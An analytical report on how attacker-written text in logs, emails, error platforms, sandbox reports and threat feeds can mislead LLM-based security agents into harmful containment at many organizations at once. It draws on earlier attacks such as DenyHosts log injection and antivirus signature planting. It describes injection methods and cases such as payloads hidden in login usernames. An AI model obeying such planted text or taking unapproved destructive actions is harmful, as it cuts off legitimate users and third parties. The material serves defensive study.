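# Attacker-written inputs that make many organizations' security agents do harm at the same time

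## Security agents that read what attackers write

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. In the last few years, SOCs have begun to hand part of this work to defensive agents, which are systems built on large language models that investigate security alerts and can recommend a response or carry one out. These responses can disrupt legitimate work. For example, isolating a machine from the network cuts off an intruder, but also cuts off whoever was working on that machine. An attacker who can trick a defensive agent into treating a healthy machine as compromised can therefore cause an outage without breaking into anything. If many organizations' agents read the same material, one well-crafted text might cause outages at many of them at the same time.

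Whether that is a serious possibility depends on how a SOC works, especially on what its agents read and what they are allowed to do before a person reviews their work.

### From a logged event to a response

Suppose a laptop in an accounts department connects to a web address for the first time. Software on the laptop logs the time, the program and the destination. This entry is part of the organization's telemetry, which consists of the logs, metrics and traces that systems record about their own activity. A central log system, called a SIEM (security information and event management) system, collects telemetry from every machine and checks it against detection rules. One rule looks for destinations on a threat-intelligence feed, a shared stream of attack reports and indicators that many organizations read. An indicator is an address, domain, file hash or similar item that someone has listed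 as a sign of an attack. The laptop's destination is on the feed, so the rule adds an alert to the queue.

Most alerts in such a queue are false alarms. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who work through the alerts with runbooks, which are written procedures for each type of alert, and who burn out from repeatedly applying the same procedure to false alarms. A good analyst also brings context that the runbook lacks, such as which machines the business cannot do without. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the firm Dariel, estimates in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026) that an analyst can spend most of an hour collecting evidence before making any judgement.

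Agents do most of their useful work at this step, which runs as a loop. Software puts the alert into the model's input, along with the agent's standing instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as one for every login from that laptop in the past day. The software runs the query and adds the result to the input. This repeats until the model outputs a verdict with a summary of the evidence. By then, everything the agent has looked up is in the same stretch of text as its instructions.

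If the verdict is that the laptop is compromised, a response tool sends commands to the laptop's security software, the firewall or the system that manages accounts. Such actions are called containment, which means isolating a machine, disabling an account, removing a file or blocking an address to stop an attack.

Security software has long taken these actions without human approval. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes three generations of it: scripts that teams wrote themselves in the 2000s, orchestration tools that run fixed sequences of steps, called playbooks, from about 2015, and agents that work out the steps for themselves since 2024. With agents, the choice of action can now depend on what a piece of free text means. A playbook that blocks every address on a list compares only one field with that list, so text in a neighbouring field can't change the result, whereas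 an agent also reads the neighbouring field and can act differently because of what it says.

Some security products now respond to detections almost immediately. In October 2026 the vendor Abstract announced a log system with built-in agents. Help Net Security's *Abstract links automated response actions directly to SIEM detection rules* (2026) reports that customers attach containment actions directly to detection rules, and the actions run as soon as a rule matches. The company's models also judge alerts and feed their verdicts into further response actions while the suspicious activity is still going on.

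### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

In 2026, a defensive agent can typically read logs from laptops, servers, cloud services and account systems, as well as suspicious emails and threat-intelligence reports. Addington's prototype, whose actions are fairly typical, can isolate a machine, block an address, revoke a user's access, kill a running program, and change the rules on who can access what. Products differ less in these abilities than in how far the agent may use them without being asked.

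The cheat sheet *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* divides autonomy into five levels, from a person doing all the work to an AI system acting while a person audits afterwards. Three are enough here. An agent can advise a person who then acts, act after a person approves, or act alone, with or without limits. Each kind of action has its own level, so the same agent may search mailboxes alone but need a person's approval for each message it deletes.

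According to CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI*, the company's ready-made security agents produce only information, summaries and recommendations by default, and the system takes no automated response actions until a customer configures them. Customers can choose the degree of autonomy for each workflow, up to fully autonomous execution. The size of any mass event would depend heavily on how many customers have configured automated responses, but the product description gives no figure.

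Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* states that the product never runs sensitive actions automatically and requires a user's explicit approval for them. Palo Alto Networks' *Get Started with Cortex AgentiX* explains that customers can mark actions that change production systems as sensitive, so the protection for those actions depends on customers marking them correctly. Microsoft takes a similar approach in Microsoft Perception, a platform of security agents it announced on November 17, 2026. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, playbooks can start by themselves when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but a team must approve high-impact actions.

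Human approval can miss an attacker's deception because the approver usually looks at the agent's own summary of the evidence. If the attacker wrote part of that evidence, the summary may repeat the deception. *Tips for Leaders* separately warns that approvers come to trust an AI system's proposals too readily, and advises having a colleague recheck a sample of the proposals they approve.

Other products act without human approval. Microsoft's Defender security products include a feature called automatic attack disruption. When the system classifies activity as an attack in progress, it cuts suspicious devices off from communication and disables user accounts. A newer function, still in preview, isolates compromised devices from most of the network. Microsoft recommends full automation for groups of devices, and even the "Semi" setting allows attack disruption to act without manual approval.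 A customer can exempt a group of devices altogether, though Microsoft advises doing this only for a limited number.

Microsoft defends the arrangement by saying that it keeps the confidence of containment actions at 99% or higher, measured on production data, and that the customer's security team can undo every action. The 99% figure is weaker evidence of safety against deliberate attempts to trigger the system than against ordinary mistakes, because it was measured on incidents that happened to occur, not on inputs designed to set off a detector. The same limitation applies to CrowdStrike's report that its triage agent agrees with the company's own analysts more than 98% of the time. Attack disruption is also not a typical defensive agent, since its detectors combine small language models with graph models, decision trees and neural networks. It does show that a very large vendor is willing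 to let software cut off customers' machines and accounts without human approval.

Two products from 2026 come closer to this case. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports on an agent, generally available since July, that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts autonomously when its confidence is high. In *Ignite 2026* (2026), a round-up of product news from November, Microsoft introduces vulnerability shielding, which protects systems with known flaws until someone installs the patch. It is in preview and on by default. Microsoft describes it as an AI-based capability that reasons over the latest threat intelligence and the customer's own environment, picks the narrowest protection that would work, and applies controls autonomously during an active attack. It therefore combines outside intelligence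 with action that needs no approval, but Microsoft does not say there whether a language model does the reasoning, or whether the reasoning draws on any text that an outsider could influence.

Slankamenac argues that an organization should let its security agent take minor, reversible steps freely and give it less authority over actions that reach further or are harder to undo. He expects leaders to accept that perhaps one or two percent of the automatic actions will be false positives that somebody has to reverse by hand. That seems reasonable for one organization whose errors are scattered over weeks, but less so if an attacker can choose when the errors happen or cause them at many organizations on the same afternoon.

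### Why the agent cannot avoid hostile text

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has to examine as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train models to respect the labels, but this training sometimes fails. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this failure by planting instructions, called the payload, in material that a model reads as data, so that the model acts on them. The injection is "indirect" because the attacker never converses with the model. Addington credits the concept to Greshake and colleagues, who had in mind material such as web pages and emails.

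A SOC's agents have to read text that attackers wrote, whereas the owner of an ordinary office assistant can lower the risk by keeping it away from strangers' documents. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that security logs record dealings with attackers, and that the attackers wrote many of the fields. A web server logs the address that each visitor requests and the name that the visitor's browser gives for itself, and the visitor can put almost anything in either. Attackers can also put text in the usernames logged from failed logins, the domain names that a machine looks up, the contents of web forms and the headers of emails.

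An outsider with no account and no access to the network can therefore write into the defender's logs by sending a single request, which the defender routinely stores. Pandey and Bhujang add that the same request can carry both the intrusion attempt and the payload. The SOC cannot simply discard the fields the attacker writes, because they often contain the evidence. For example, the hostile database command that an analyst needs to see is in the requested address.

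### Hiding an intrusion or provoking a response

An attacker might want one of two opposite things from a defensive agent. The first is for the agent to call the attacker's break-in harmless. Pandey and Bhujang tested attempts to do this. They counted an attempt as successful when the model labelled a malicious event benign, left the attack out of its summary or advised doing nothing. They gave the model no tools to act with.

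The other aim is to make the agent respond to something harmless, which is called false-positive containment. When an attacker provokes it on purpose, the outage is a self-inflicted denial of service, because the defender's own response does the damage. The attacker can inject instructions that tell the agent what to do, or plant false evidence of an attack that makes the harmful response look justified. Addington's set of 50 synthetic incidents includes ten logs with injected instructions and five with forged entries that implicate the organization's own machines. A GPT-4 agent without safeguards took a destructive or incorrect action in 22% of these cases. Addington pools the two groups, and an "incorrect" action may also be one that helps an intruder, so it is unclear how many of these actions were provoked outages.

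A defense that stops attackers from hiding an intrusion often will not stop them from pushing an agent into harmful action. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model should be unable to advise inaction unless it can point to explicit evidence that a machine can check. This is sensible for their problem, because it makes an intrusion harder to hide. But it does not help an organization whose agent is being pushed towards action, and an agent that treats every doubt as danger may be easier to push.

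### One text, many organizations

The second aim is the one that could harm many organizations at once. If one attacker-written text reaches their defensive agents, a large share of the agents might carry out the same harmful containment within a short time. The likelihood of this and the damage it would do depend on how many agents the text reaches, how often it misleads a single agent, whether the agents that fail all fail on the same text, and how many of them can act before a person intervenes. Researchers have hijacked single agents in laboratory tests, but a mass event through language-model agents is so far hypothetical, and neither Addington nor Pandey and Bhujang report one.

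The damage could take two forms. In the first, each agent harms its own organization by isolating machines, disabling user accounts or deleting a file that staff need. The result is many separate outages, each of which the organization's own SOC can see and reverse. This is difficult for the attacker because organizations differ, so the text has to point to something that nearly all of them have, such as a widely used program.

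In the second, many organizations together cut off one third party. Addington describes an agent that wrongly judges a Microsoft update server's address to be malicious and blocks it at the firewall, so a whole enterprise stops receiving security updates. In his example, the model makes the mistake without an attacker's prompting, and the enterprise itself is harmed. If an attacker instead induced thousands of agents to block one payment company's domain, the company would lose its customers, while each organization would lose a single supplier for a while.

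Rules that grade actions by consequence work badly for this second form, because each organization counts only the consequences to itself. IT-Online gives blocking a known malicious domain as an example of a narrow step an agent can take within seconds when the evidence is clear. That is right for a single SOC, which can easily lift the block later. But the payment company runs none of the agents, so it cannot lift the blocks itself. It has to find out which organizations have blocked it and persuade each one to lift the block.

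## Earlier attacks that turned automatic defences on their owners

Attackers could provoke harmful responses from security software long before it contained language models. Older defences blocked an address or removed a file when a packet, log line or file matched a fixed pattern. An attacker who knew the pattern could deliberately produce a match, and so choose what the defence would harm. Some of these attacks affected one defender at a time, while others spread because many organizations used the same signature, drew on the same sample service or acted on the same complaints.

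### Blocking an address of the attacker's choice

The simplest of these attacks needs only a forged source address. Every internet packet has a field for the address it came from, and the sender's computer fills in that field. Suppose a firewall automatically blocks any address that appears to be scanning the network for open services. An attacker can send it a few scan packets with a supplier's address in the source field, and the firewall will block the supplier. Any replies go to the supplier, but the attacker doesn't need them. The attack fails against a firewall that reacts only to completed connections, because completing one normally requires the sender to answer a reply that the attacker never receives.

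The harm stays within one network, since the attacker has to provoke each firewall separately. Internet providers could prevent most forgery by dropping any packet that leaves a customer's network with a source address from outside that network. A standard has recommended this since 1998, but Active Countermeasures' *TOR Network DOS Attack* points out that the problem persists 26 years later because not all providers do it.

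In June 2007 Daniel Cid showed that a line of text could have the same effect. *Log injection* examined DenyHosts, BlockHosts and Fail2ban, three free programs that watch a server's login records and block any address with too many failed attempts. (Cid disclosed that he had written a log-analysis program himself.) All three programs watched SSH, the usual service for logging in to a server remotely. A program that connects to SSH is supposed to start by announcing its protocol version. If it sends something else, the server refuses the connection and copies what it received into the log, followed by the sender's real address.

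Cid sent text that imitated the server's log message about a rejected user and included an address of his choice. DenyHosts looked for that message anywhere in a line, so it found the imitation inside the entry about the faulty version announcement and counted a failed login against that address. After five repeats, the default limit, it added the address to the server's list of blocked addresses. The list also accepted a wildcard that stands for every address, and when Cid supplied it, the server stopped accepting SSH connections from anyone. A crafted user name in a file-transfer login caused the same kind of error in BlockHosts, as did an imitated message about a refused administrator login in Fail2ban.

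Cid demonstrated all this on test machines and reported no victims. The DenyHosts website claimed more than 6,000 users. An attacker could have sent the same text to every server running the vulnerable version, since all of them had the same faulty rule, and so could have attacked many organizations. The attack would not have spread by itself, though, so the attacker would have had to connect to each server separately.

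A one-character fix made the DenyHosts pattern match only when the message that attackers imitated came last on the line. A forged copy can't come last, because the server adds the real address after it. The Fail2ban and BlockHosts developers released patches. DenyHosts had no official patch when Cid published, but Grant's *CVE-2007-4323* lists fixes from several Linux distributions.

The security researcher Tavis Ormandy objected to Cid's announcement. In *Re: Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts*, Ormandy (2007) wrote that he had reported similar attacks the year before, had warned the programs' authors that there were undoubtedly more, and thought the software "fundamentally flawed". Cid (2007), replying under the same title, agreed that log injection was not new, but explained that the earlier patches protected the user name field, whereas his attack used the protocol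 version field. The exchange supports Ormandy's view more than Cid's, because the patches had closed one way for a stranger to write into the log but left another open.

### Teaching a filter to block normal traffic

A person wrote the rules in DenyHosts, but researchers in the early 2000s were also building systems that wrote their own, because worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) could spread faster than people could analyse them. These systems, called automatic signature generators, watch a network, pick out traffic that looks suspicious and search it for recurring strings of bytes. Each string becomes a signature, and a filter at the edge of the network drops any incoming traffic that contains it.

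Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described how to turn an automatic signature generator against its own network. The attacker gets the generator to produce a signature that matches normal traffic, which the filter then blocks. In the full paper, published in *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection* (Zamboni and Kruegel, 2006), they report a test on Autograph, a generator that treated a machine as suspicious once too many of its connection attempts had failed.

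In their attack, two machines under their control first sent connection requests so malformed that most networks would refuse them, so Autograph classed the machines as scanners. The machines then opened ordinary connections and sent pieces of a normal request for a web page. Each round used 30 random pieces, each sent over 50 connections. Autograph found the same bytes recurring in suspicious traffic and wrote signatures for them. At every setting where the pieces were long enough for Autograph to use, at least eight rounds in ten produced a signature, and one signature is enough to block the page. Many of the signatures were so general that they would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer.

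Chung and Mok ran their test in a laboratory, and nobody outside it lost any service. They made the test harder by first putting the target requests on Autograph's list of harmless strings. However, the recorded traffic they fed Autograph came only from the two attacking machines, which made the test easier because it lacked the scans and small worm outbreaks that fill a real network's suspicious traffic. They argued that 20 machines sending more copies would outweigh this noise, but they didn't try it.

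Chung and Mok criticized the remedies that other researchers had proposed. Having a person check each signature gives up the speed that justified the system, and in their experience administrators would switch it off. Comparing new signatures with a stored sample of normal traffic takes a lot of memory and time. It also can't protect traffic that doesn't exist yet, so an attacker who knows what an unreleased document will contain can have the filter ready to block it on the day it comes out. In *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok (2007) also presented two attacks that pass a check against normal traffic. From their analysis and experiments with two newer signature generators, they concluded that these attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

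One proposed remedy was to have monitors at many sites, across several organizations, check whether a signature caused false alarms before anyone used it. Chung and Mok replied that an attacker can defeat this by attacking all the sites in parallel. Agreement among the sites is good evidence only if the attacker could not have reached most of them, and a network open to the internet is easy to reach. If the sites then adopted the signature, they would all block the same legitimate traffic. Chung and Mok argued that a shared signature could cause this failure across organizations, but they did not demonstrate it.

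### Making a virus scanner delete harmless files

A virus scanner can delete or quarantine a file, so an attacker may be able to destroy a harmless file by getting a few bytes that match a malware signature into it. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, tested this on four commercial scanners and on ClamAV, a free one. Commercial vendors keep their signatures secret, so the team first had to work out which bytes triggered detection. They altered 9,969 malware samples piece by piece and scanned each altered version. If the scanner no longer flagged a sample after a change, the altered bytes were part of the signature.

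On average across the five scanners, 38% of the recovered signatures were simple byte patterns. Most of the rest were hashes, which are useless for planting because each is a fingerprint of a whole file or a large part of one. The team inserted the byte patterns into harmless programs, and on average 68% of the patterns still raised an alarm, ranging from 23% for one commercial product to 95% for ClamAV. A scanner that raises such an alarm checks that the bytes are present but not whether they do anything malicious there.

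An attacker can plant the bytes without access to the victim's computer if a program there writes outsiders' text to disk. In one demonstration, an attacker guessing passwords enters a signature as the user name. The server logs the failed login, and ClamAV, if set to remove infected files, removes the whole log. This erases the evidence of the guessing and may stop programs such as Fail2ban from working, because they read the same log. In another, a single email containing a signature causes a commercial scanner to quarantine or delete a user's inbox, because the mail program Thunderbird stores the messages in one file. In a third, a website plants a signature in a cookie's name, and the scanner blocks the browser's entire cookie store, so the user has to log in to websites again.

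All customers of a vendor receive the same signatures, so a planted string that works on one customer's scanner should work on most of the others. It mostly won't work on other vendors' scanners, since Wressnegger and colleagues found that only 5.2% of signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's. But the differences between vendors also help the attacker. An organization that uses one vendor's product to screen incoming mail and another's on its laptops is unlikely to catch the planted bytes at the gateway, because the mail product has no signature for them.

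The paper also recounts an incident outside the laboratory that could have reached many parties at once. In 2014 the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of all transactions in the currency, contained the signature of an old virus called Stoned, so Microsoft's scanner mistook the file for malware and removed it. Everyone who runs the full Bitcoin software keeps a copy of the blockchain, so whoever inserted the bytes got them onto thousands of strangers' disks without contacting any of them. Copies of the scanner shared the same virus signature, so the same bytes could trigger a deletion on many machines. Wressnegger and colleagues don't report how many people were affected, and say it is unclear who was responsible and whether it was more than a proof of concept.

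They recommend some quick remedies, such as applying a signature only to the type of file it was written for and exempting certain files from quarantine. Mail programs can store each message in a separate file, as Apple Mail does, so that the user loses only one message to a planted signature. In the long run, they consider it "challenging yet necessary" for signatures to take account of context and meaning, so that a scanner checks whether a pattern is part of working malicious code.

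### A doctored sample passed between antivirus companies

No antivirus company sees all new malware, so the companies share samples. Many of them use VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and see which scanners flag it. This saves a lot of work, but it also lets a stranger's upload influence what many companies detect.

In August 2015 Reuters reported an allegation that Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had faked malware to damage its competitors. In iTnews' version of the report, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, two former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and claimed that some of the rivals' products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The alleged motive was partly to punish smaller companies for copying Kaspersky's work. Dark Reading's *Reuters: Kaspersky Denies Sabotaging Competitors' AV* (2015) dates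 the peak of the alleged sabotage to 2009 to 2013.

According to the former employees, Kaspersky staff studied how rival products recognized malware, then doctored a copy of a common, harmless file to look malicious. If the copy resembled the original closely enough, the rivals' products would flag the original too. Microsoft was a target because many smaller companies followed its lead, according to the Reuters text in the Lincoln Daily News. One mistaken detection at Microsoft could therefore have led to others without further effort from the attacker.

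Kaspersky denied the story, which its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, called "complete BS" (Krebs on Security, 2015), and presented itself as a victim. Its statement said that an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012, causing false alarms at several companies (Kaspersky Lab, 2015). The company told Reuters that its own products had misclassified files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam in November 2012. The statement also said that Kaspersky had earlier run its own experiment on the problem and discussed it openly with the industry. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security that both firms had looked for ways to expose companies that blindly accepted their rivals' malware reports.

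The claim that Kaspersky ran a sabotage campaign depends on two anonymous former employees and remains unproven. There is much better evidence that somebody could make several companies flag clean files by uploading doctored ones, since Kaspersky itself describes this happening. The size of the damage is unknown. Security executives told Reuters that false alarms have many causes, and that companies catch many such incidents after only a few customers have been affected. According to Kaspersky's statement, leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013, where they compared incidents and worked on a plan of action.

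### Complaints about traffic that Tor relays never sent

In October 2024 an attacker targeted Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that pass traffic along so that nobody can easily trace who is visiting which website. The attacker sent connection requests to the SSH port of machines all over the internet, forging the source addresses to be those of Tor relays. CyberInsider's *Tor Relays Targeted in IP Spoofing Campaign Causing Widespread Disruptions* reports that Tor's co-founder Roger Dingledine thought it most likely that monitoring systems at the receiving end classified the requests as scans and sent automated complaints to the companies hosting the relays, and that some of those companies then acted against the relays.

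The Tor Project's account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), dates the first complaints to October 20 and names the hosting companies OVH and Hetzner among the recipients. The attacker also forged the addresses of Tor's directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays. The attack is the nearest precedent for the kind of mass event in which many organizations cut off one third party. The attacker did not break into any systems or contact the hosting companies, and the organizations that complained presumably believed they were helping.

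The complaints went beyond what the evidence could support. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) reports that the complaints accused relays of many failed SSH logins, although most of the relays had sent no SSH traffic. A login attempt requires a completed connection, which someone forging a source address can't normally make. Many of the complaints came from a single company. In *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*, a network operator complained to colleagues that this company claimed to have logged 1.3 billion attacks in one day. The company also looked up suspect addresses on VirusTotal and treated a bad result as confirmation, which is weak evidence if the result comes from other people's reports of the same forged traffic.

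Estimates of the harm differ. The Tor Project acknowledged that a few relays had temporarily gone offline and that some hosting companies were blocking its directory authorities, but reported no effect on users. OCCRP's *Unknown Hackers Crashed the Darknet During the US Election* describes greater harm in its title and quotes a blog where the attackers boasted of partly halting Tor. The Tor Project had reason to reassure its users, but the attackers had at least as much reason to exaggerate.

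One relay operator, Pierre Bourdon, had noticed that his machines were receiving replies to requests they had never sent, a typical sign of forgery. Volunteers and the security company GreyNoise helped trace the packets to their origin, which went offline on November 7. gus gave relay operators a template letter to send to hosting companies that had suspended them. Someone else could still launch the same attack from another network, as long as hosting companies act on automated complaints without checking them.

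### From a fixed rule to a judgement

Each of these defences used a fixed rule that looked for a specific phrase in a log line, string of bytes or number of failed connections. To trick such a rule, an attacker has to produce a match, and an input that matches once will match every time, on every copy of the rule. The owner can often fix the exact flaw in the rule. A defensive agent instead judges what a text means, so an attacker doesn't need any particular wording and can rephrase an attempt that fails. The same wording may mislead the agent on one run and not on the next. The agent is also harder to repair precisely, because nobody can point to the part of a language model that misread a log, as they could point to the missing character in DenyHosts.

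Agents give an attacker more places to write. Cid had to find a field that DenyHosts would search, and another when the programs' authors had protected the first. An attacker can skip this search if an agent reads the whole entry. An attacker can also give an agent instructions. DenyHosts, Autograph and the virus scanners had no way to follow instructions in their input, so the attacks on them worked entirely through false evidence. Cid did warn that an attacker's log text could make some cruder blocking tools execute commands, which is the closest thing to an exception.

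An attacker who deceives an agent such as Addington's prototype can also cause more kinds of harm, because the agent can take more kinds of action than earlier tools could. DenyHosts could only refuse connections, and a virus scanner could only block or remove files.

A language model might have avoided several of the older mistakes. Anyone who reads all of Cid's log line can see that the visitor typed the sentence about a refused user. A reader who knows what a blockchain file is would be unlikely to delete one because it contains a few bytes from an old virus. A language model can take into account the context and meaning that Wressnegger and colleagues wanted signatures to include, at least when nobody has written the surrounding text to mislead it. This is an inference from how the old rules failed, since the researchers who studied them did not test language models.

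A better reading of the log would have helped much less in the Tor case. A forged packet looks the same as a genuine one, so an agent reading the log would see what looked like a Tor relay scanning for SSH servers. To avoid the mistake, the agent would have to know that senders can forge such packets, look for a completed connection, and do nothing if it found none. A fixed rule that ignores incomplete connections does the same thing with less computation, and an attacker can't override it by writing text into the log.

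## How one text reaches many agents

An attacker who wants many organizations' agents to make the same mistake first has to get the same text to them. Text that reaches many organizations' agents is a shared input. The attacker needs somewhere to write it, the software that carries it has to keep enough of it for the attack to work, and each agent has to open it. Researchers have tested some of the several ways to create a shared input much more thoroughly than others.

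### Logs that any visitor can write to

Since any visitor can write into a public server's logs, an attacker can reach thousands of organizations by sending each of them the same request. Pandey and Bhujang call this a "zero-cost delivery channel", and it does cost almost nothing. But the attacker has to complete a connection to each server, so the forged source addresses that worked against Tor's relays would not work here. A well-connected machine can send one packet to every address in the older, IPv4 part of the internet in under an hour, though full web requests take longer.

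Log fields can hold enough text to carry an attacker's instructions. In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant at that security company hid instructions in web requests, in the user name of an SSH login and in a failed Windows login. Windows documentation limits user names to 20 characters, but Windows recorded all 240 characters he sent, 120 in the user name field and 120 in the field beside it. In his demonstration, he instructed a model through the planted text to attribute the failed login to a payroll workstation. The model did so in its summary and recommended checking that workstation's address for signs of compromise.

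Domain names leave less room for a payload, because a name can have at most 253 characters, normally without spaces. An outsider can get a name into an organization's records by causing a machine there to look it up, for example by sending an email from that domain. Pandey and Bhujang, who generated their logs artificially, point out that real log systems shorten entries and rewrite them into standard formats, which could help or hinder an attacker. Neither they nor LevelBlue measured how many real systems would pass on a payload intact.

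Text that survives in the log may still never reach a model. Many log assistants search the stored entries and give the model only those most similar to the analyst's question. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs of such an assistant with five small open models and a payload in the field for the browser's name. When one planted entry sat among 100, the search never selected it. A version worded to resemble the analyst's question was always selected among 100 entries but never among 50. Several copies among 100 entries always got through the search, although the models then rarely followed them. An attacker can't see details such as the number of entries from outside, and they differ between organizations, so one text would probably reach some agents and miss others.

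An attacker can probably reach an agent that investigates alerts more easily than an assistant that searches, because the agent starts from the entry that raised the alert.

### Mass email

An email can hold far more text than a log field, and an attacker with a mailing list can reach almost any organization. Defensive agents often examine messages that a filter has flagged or an employee has reported, so the attacker, unlike a typical phisher, wants the message to look suspicious.

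Mail providers make this harder by comparing messages across customers and removing a campaign from many inboxes at once. The attacker can respond by varying the wording, since an agent that reads for meaning doesn't need identical text. The timing is also hard to control, because a filter may flag the message on arrival, but employees open and report their mail over hours or days. All this is inferred from how email works, and the tests described here did not involve sending payloads to security agents by mass email.

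### Platforms that record errors and blocked requests

Many companies rent services that collect their software's errors or filter their web traffic, and some let agents read the resulting records. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) explains how a stranger's text gets into these records. When a program fails to process something a visitor typed, it usually logs an error message that includes the visitor's text. A visitor can add text to the log this way without special access, by typing something that causes an error.

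Shah stored 42 entries in Amazon's cloud, 32 with planted commands and ten harmless. They covered five kinds of record, from application logs to the output of automated software builds. He tested how models respond to the entries, and their obedience ranged from none to nearly total. Because he wrote the entries himself, he didn't test whether a stranger could create them. He also tested commercial filters meant to catch injected instructions. Microsoft's flagged one of the 32 entries and Google's flagged none, although both recognized the same payloads without the log formatting. A filter that works on bare instructions may therefore miss them when they look like ordinary log entries.

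Researchers at the security company Tenet demonstrated attacks through real platforms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026). Cloudflare, which filters web traffic, copies each blocked request word for word into the customer's log. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare will block, so that an agent reviewing blocked requests will read it. Datadog, a monitoring service, accepts error reports from anyone with a key that customers routinely leave public on their websites. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys. Sentry, an error-tracking service, has its own AI, which read a fake report and passed on the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, so the next agent received the attacker's text from a source it trusted.

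Infosecurity Magazine repeats Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, which seems too strong. The article supports the claim by noting that 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a customer is exposed only if it also lets an agent read the records and act on its systems, and the article doesn't report how many do. In addition, Tenet's targets were coding assistants, which have different tools from a SOC's agents.

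The attacker still has to write to each customer's records separately. But all customers of one platform receive records in the same format, so a text that survives for one customer should survive for the others.

### Malware samples and sandbox reports

A file uploaded once can reach many security vendors without further effort from the attacker. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues followed files from upload to blocking. They wrote a program that collects a few details about the machine it runs on, encodes them in a web address under the researchers' own domain, and contacts that address. They submitted it to 30 vendors, many of which run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching what a file does. Each run also produced a new copy of the program containing the details collected so far.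 If a vendor shared that copy and another machine ran it, the new request included details from every earlier run in the chain.

Vendors usually ran the file within five minutes of submission. New recipients kept appearing for up to four weeks, and many of them were organizations the researchers couldn't identify. Some vendors blocked the domain within an hour, while others took up to ten days.

This is the best evidence that a stranger can get a domain blocked by uploading a file. The domain did nothing except receive the program's requests, and both the program and its traffic carried a disclaimer. But the program collected details of a machine and sent them away, as spyware does, so the vendors' suspicion was reasonable. The domain was also obscure, and vendors probably take more care before blocking a bank or a large software company. Galloway and colleagues did not test whether they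 do.

Attackers can influence how far a file spreads. The Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026), which discusses the same research, reports that hundreds of malware samples check public lists of sandbox addresses to avoid analysis. This reduces the number of vendors that receive intelligence by 25%. An attacker who wants many vendors to analyse a file can leave out the check.

A file can be classified as malicious because it resembles known malware. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration in which McAfee researchers altered a ransomware sample and uploaded the variants to VirusTotal. Detection systems that used VirusTotal's data then classified the variants as the same ransomware.

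A file can also carry free text. The file's author chooses its name, the company and product listed as its source, and any readable strings inside it. Analysis tools commonly extract these, and some malware already contains sentences addressed to language models. Longer text could plausibly pass from a sandbox report to another company's agent, but Galloway and colleagues tracked only web addresses.

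### Threat-intelligence feeds and shared reports

A poisoned threat-intelligence feed is especially dangerous because subscribers use it to decide what to act on. A vendor's analysts write its paid feed, members write to a sharing group, and anyone with a blog or social-media account can contribute to open sources. Entries in the common formats combine structured fields with free text. Unlike a firewall that imports the same feed, an agent may also read the free text, which could contain false evidence or an instruction.

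In many cases a person still prepares what organizations share. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organizations, who described largely manual work. Only three used language models for it. A person would probably notice instructions to the reader in a description, but could more easily miss a false indicator. The paper also tested three recent models on the same work. They separated malicious indicators from harmless ones better than fixed rules did, but found only a fraction of the indicators and struggled to support their claims with evidence. The paper concludes that an expert has to review every step.

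Automated systems make some mistakes that an attacker could exploit. *TIBlender* (2026) presents a system that builds threat reports from social-media posts. Two security engineers checked a sample and found 20 reports that described no actionable threat. In 12 of these, the system had listed the website of a security news outlet, vendor or reference source as an indicator because the original post discussed something published there. Reports with no actionable threat were rare, at 11 in 500 among those whose indicators also appeared in public feeds. But nobody was trying to cause these mistakes, and an attacker could write many posts that mention a chosen company's website alongside a real attack.

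Outsiders know little about how feeds check what they receive. *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (2024) describes earlier research that found few feeds explain how they collect their data. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) states that all feeds of abusive websites contain false positives, such as link-shortening services, which are harmless themselves but which criminals also use. An attacker could therefore get a shared service listed without forging anything, by putting real malware on it and waiting for someone to report it.

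#### How far a false entry spreads

Paid feeds overlap little. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to the feeds of two leading vendors and found an overlap of 2.5% to 4.0% for the attackers they tracked. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) summarizes a comparison by Li and colleagues, in which most public and private feeds did not overlap and there were many false positives. An entry that an attacker got into one paid feed would therefore reach that feed's customers but few others.

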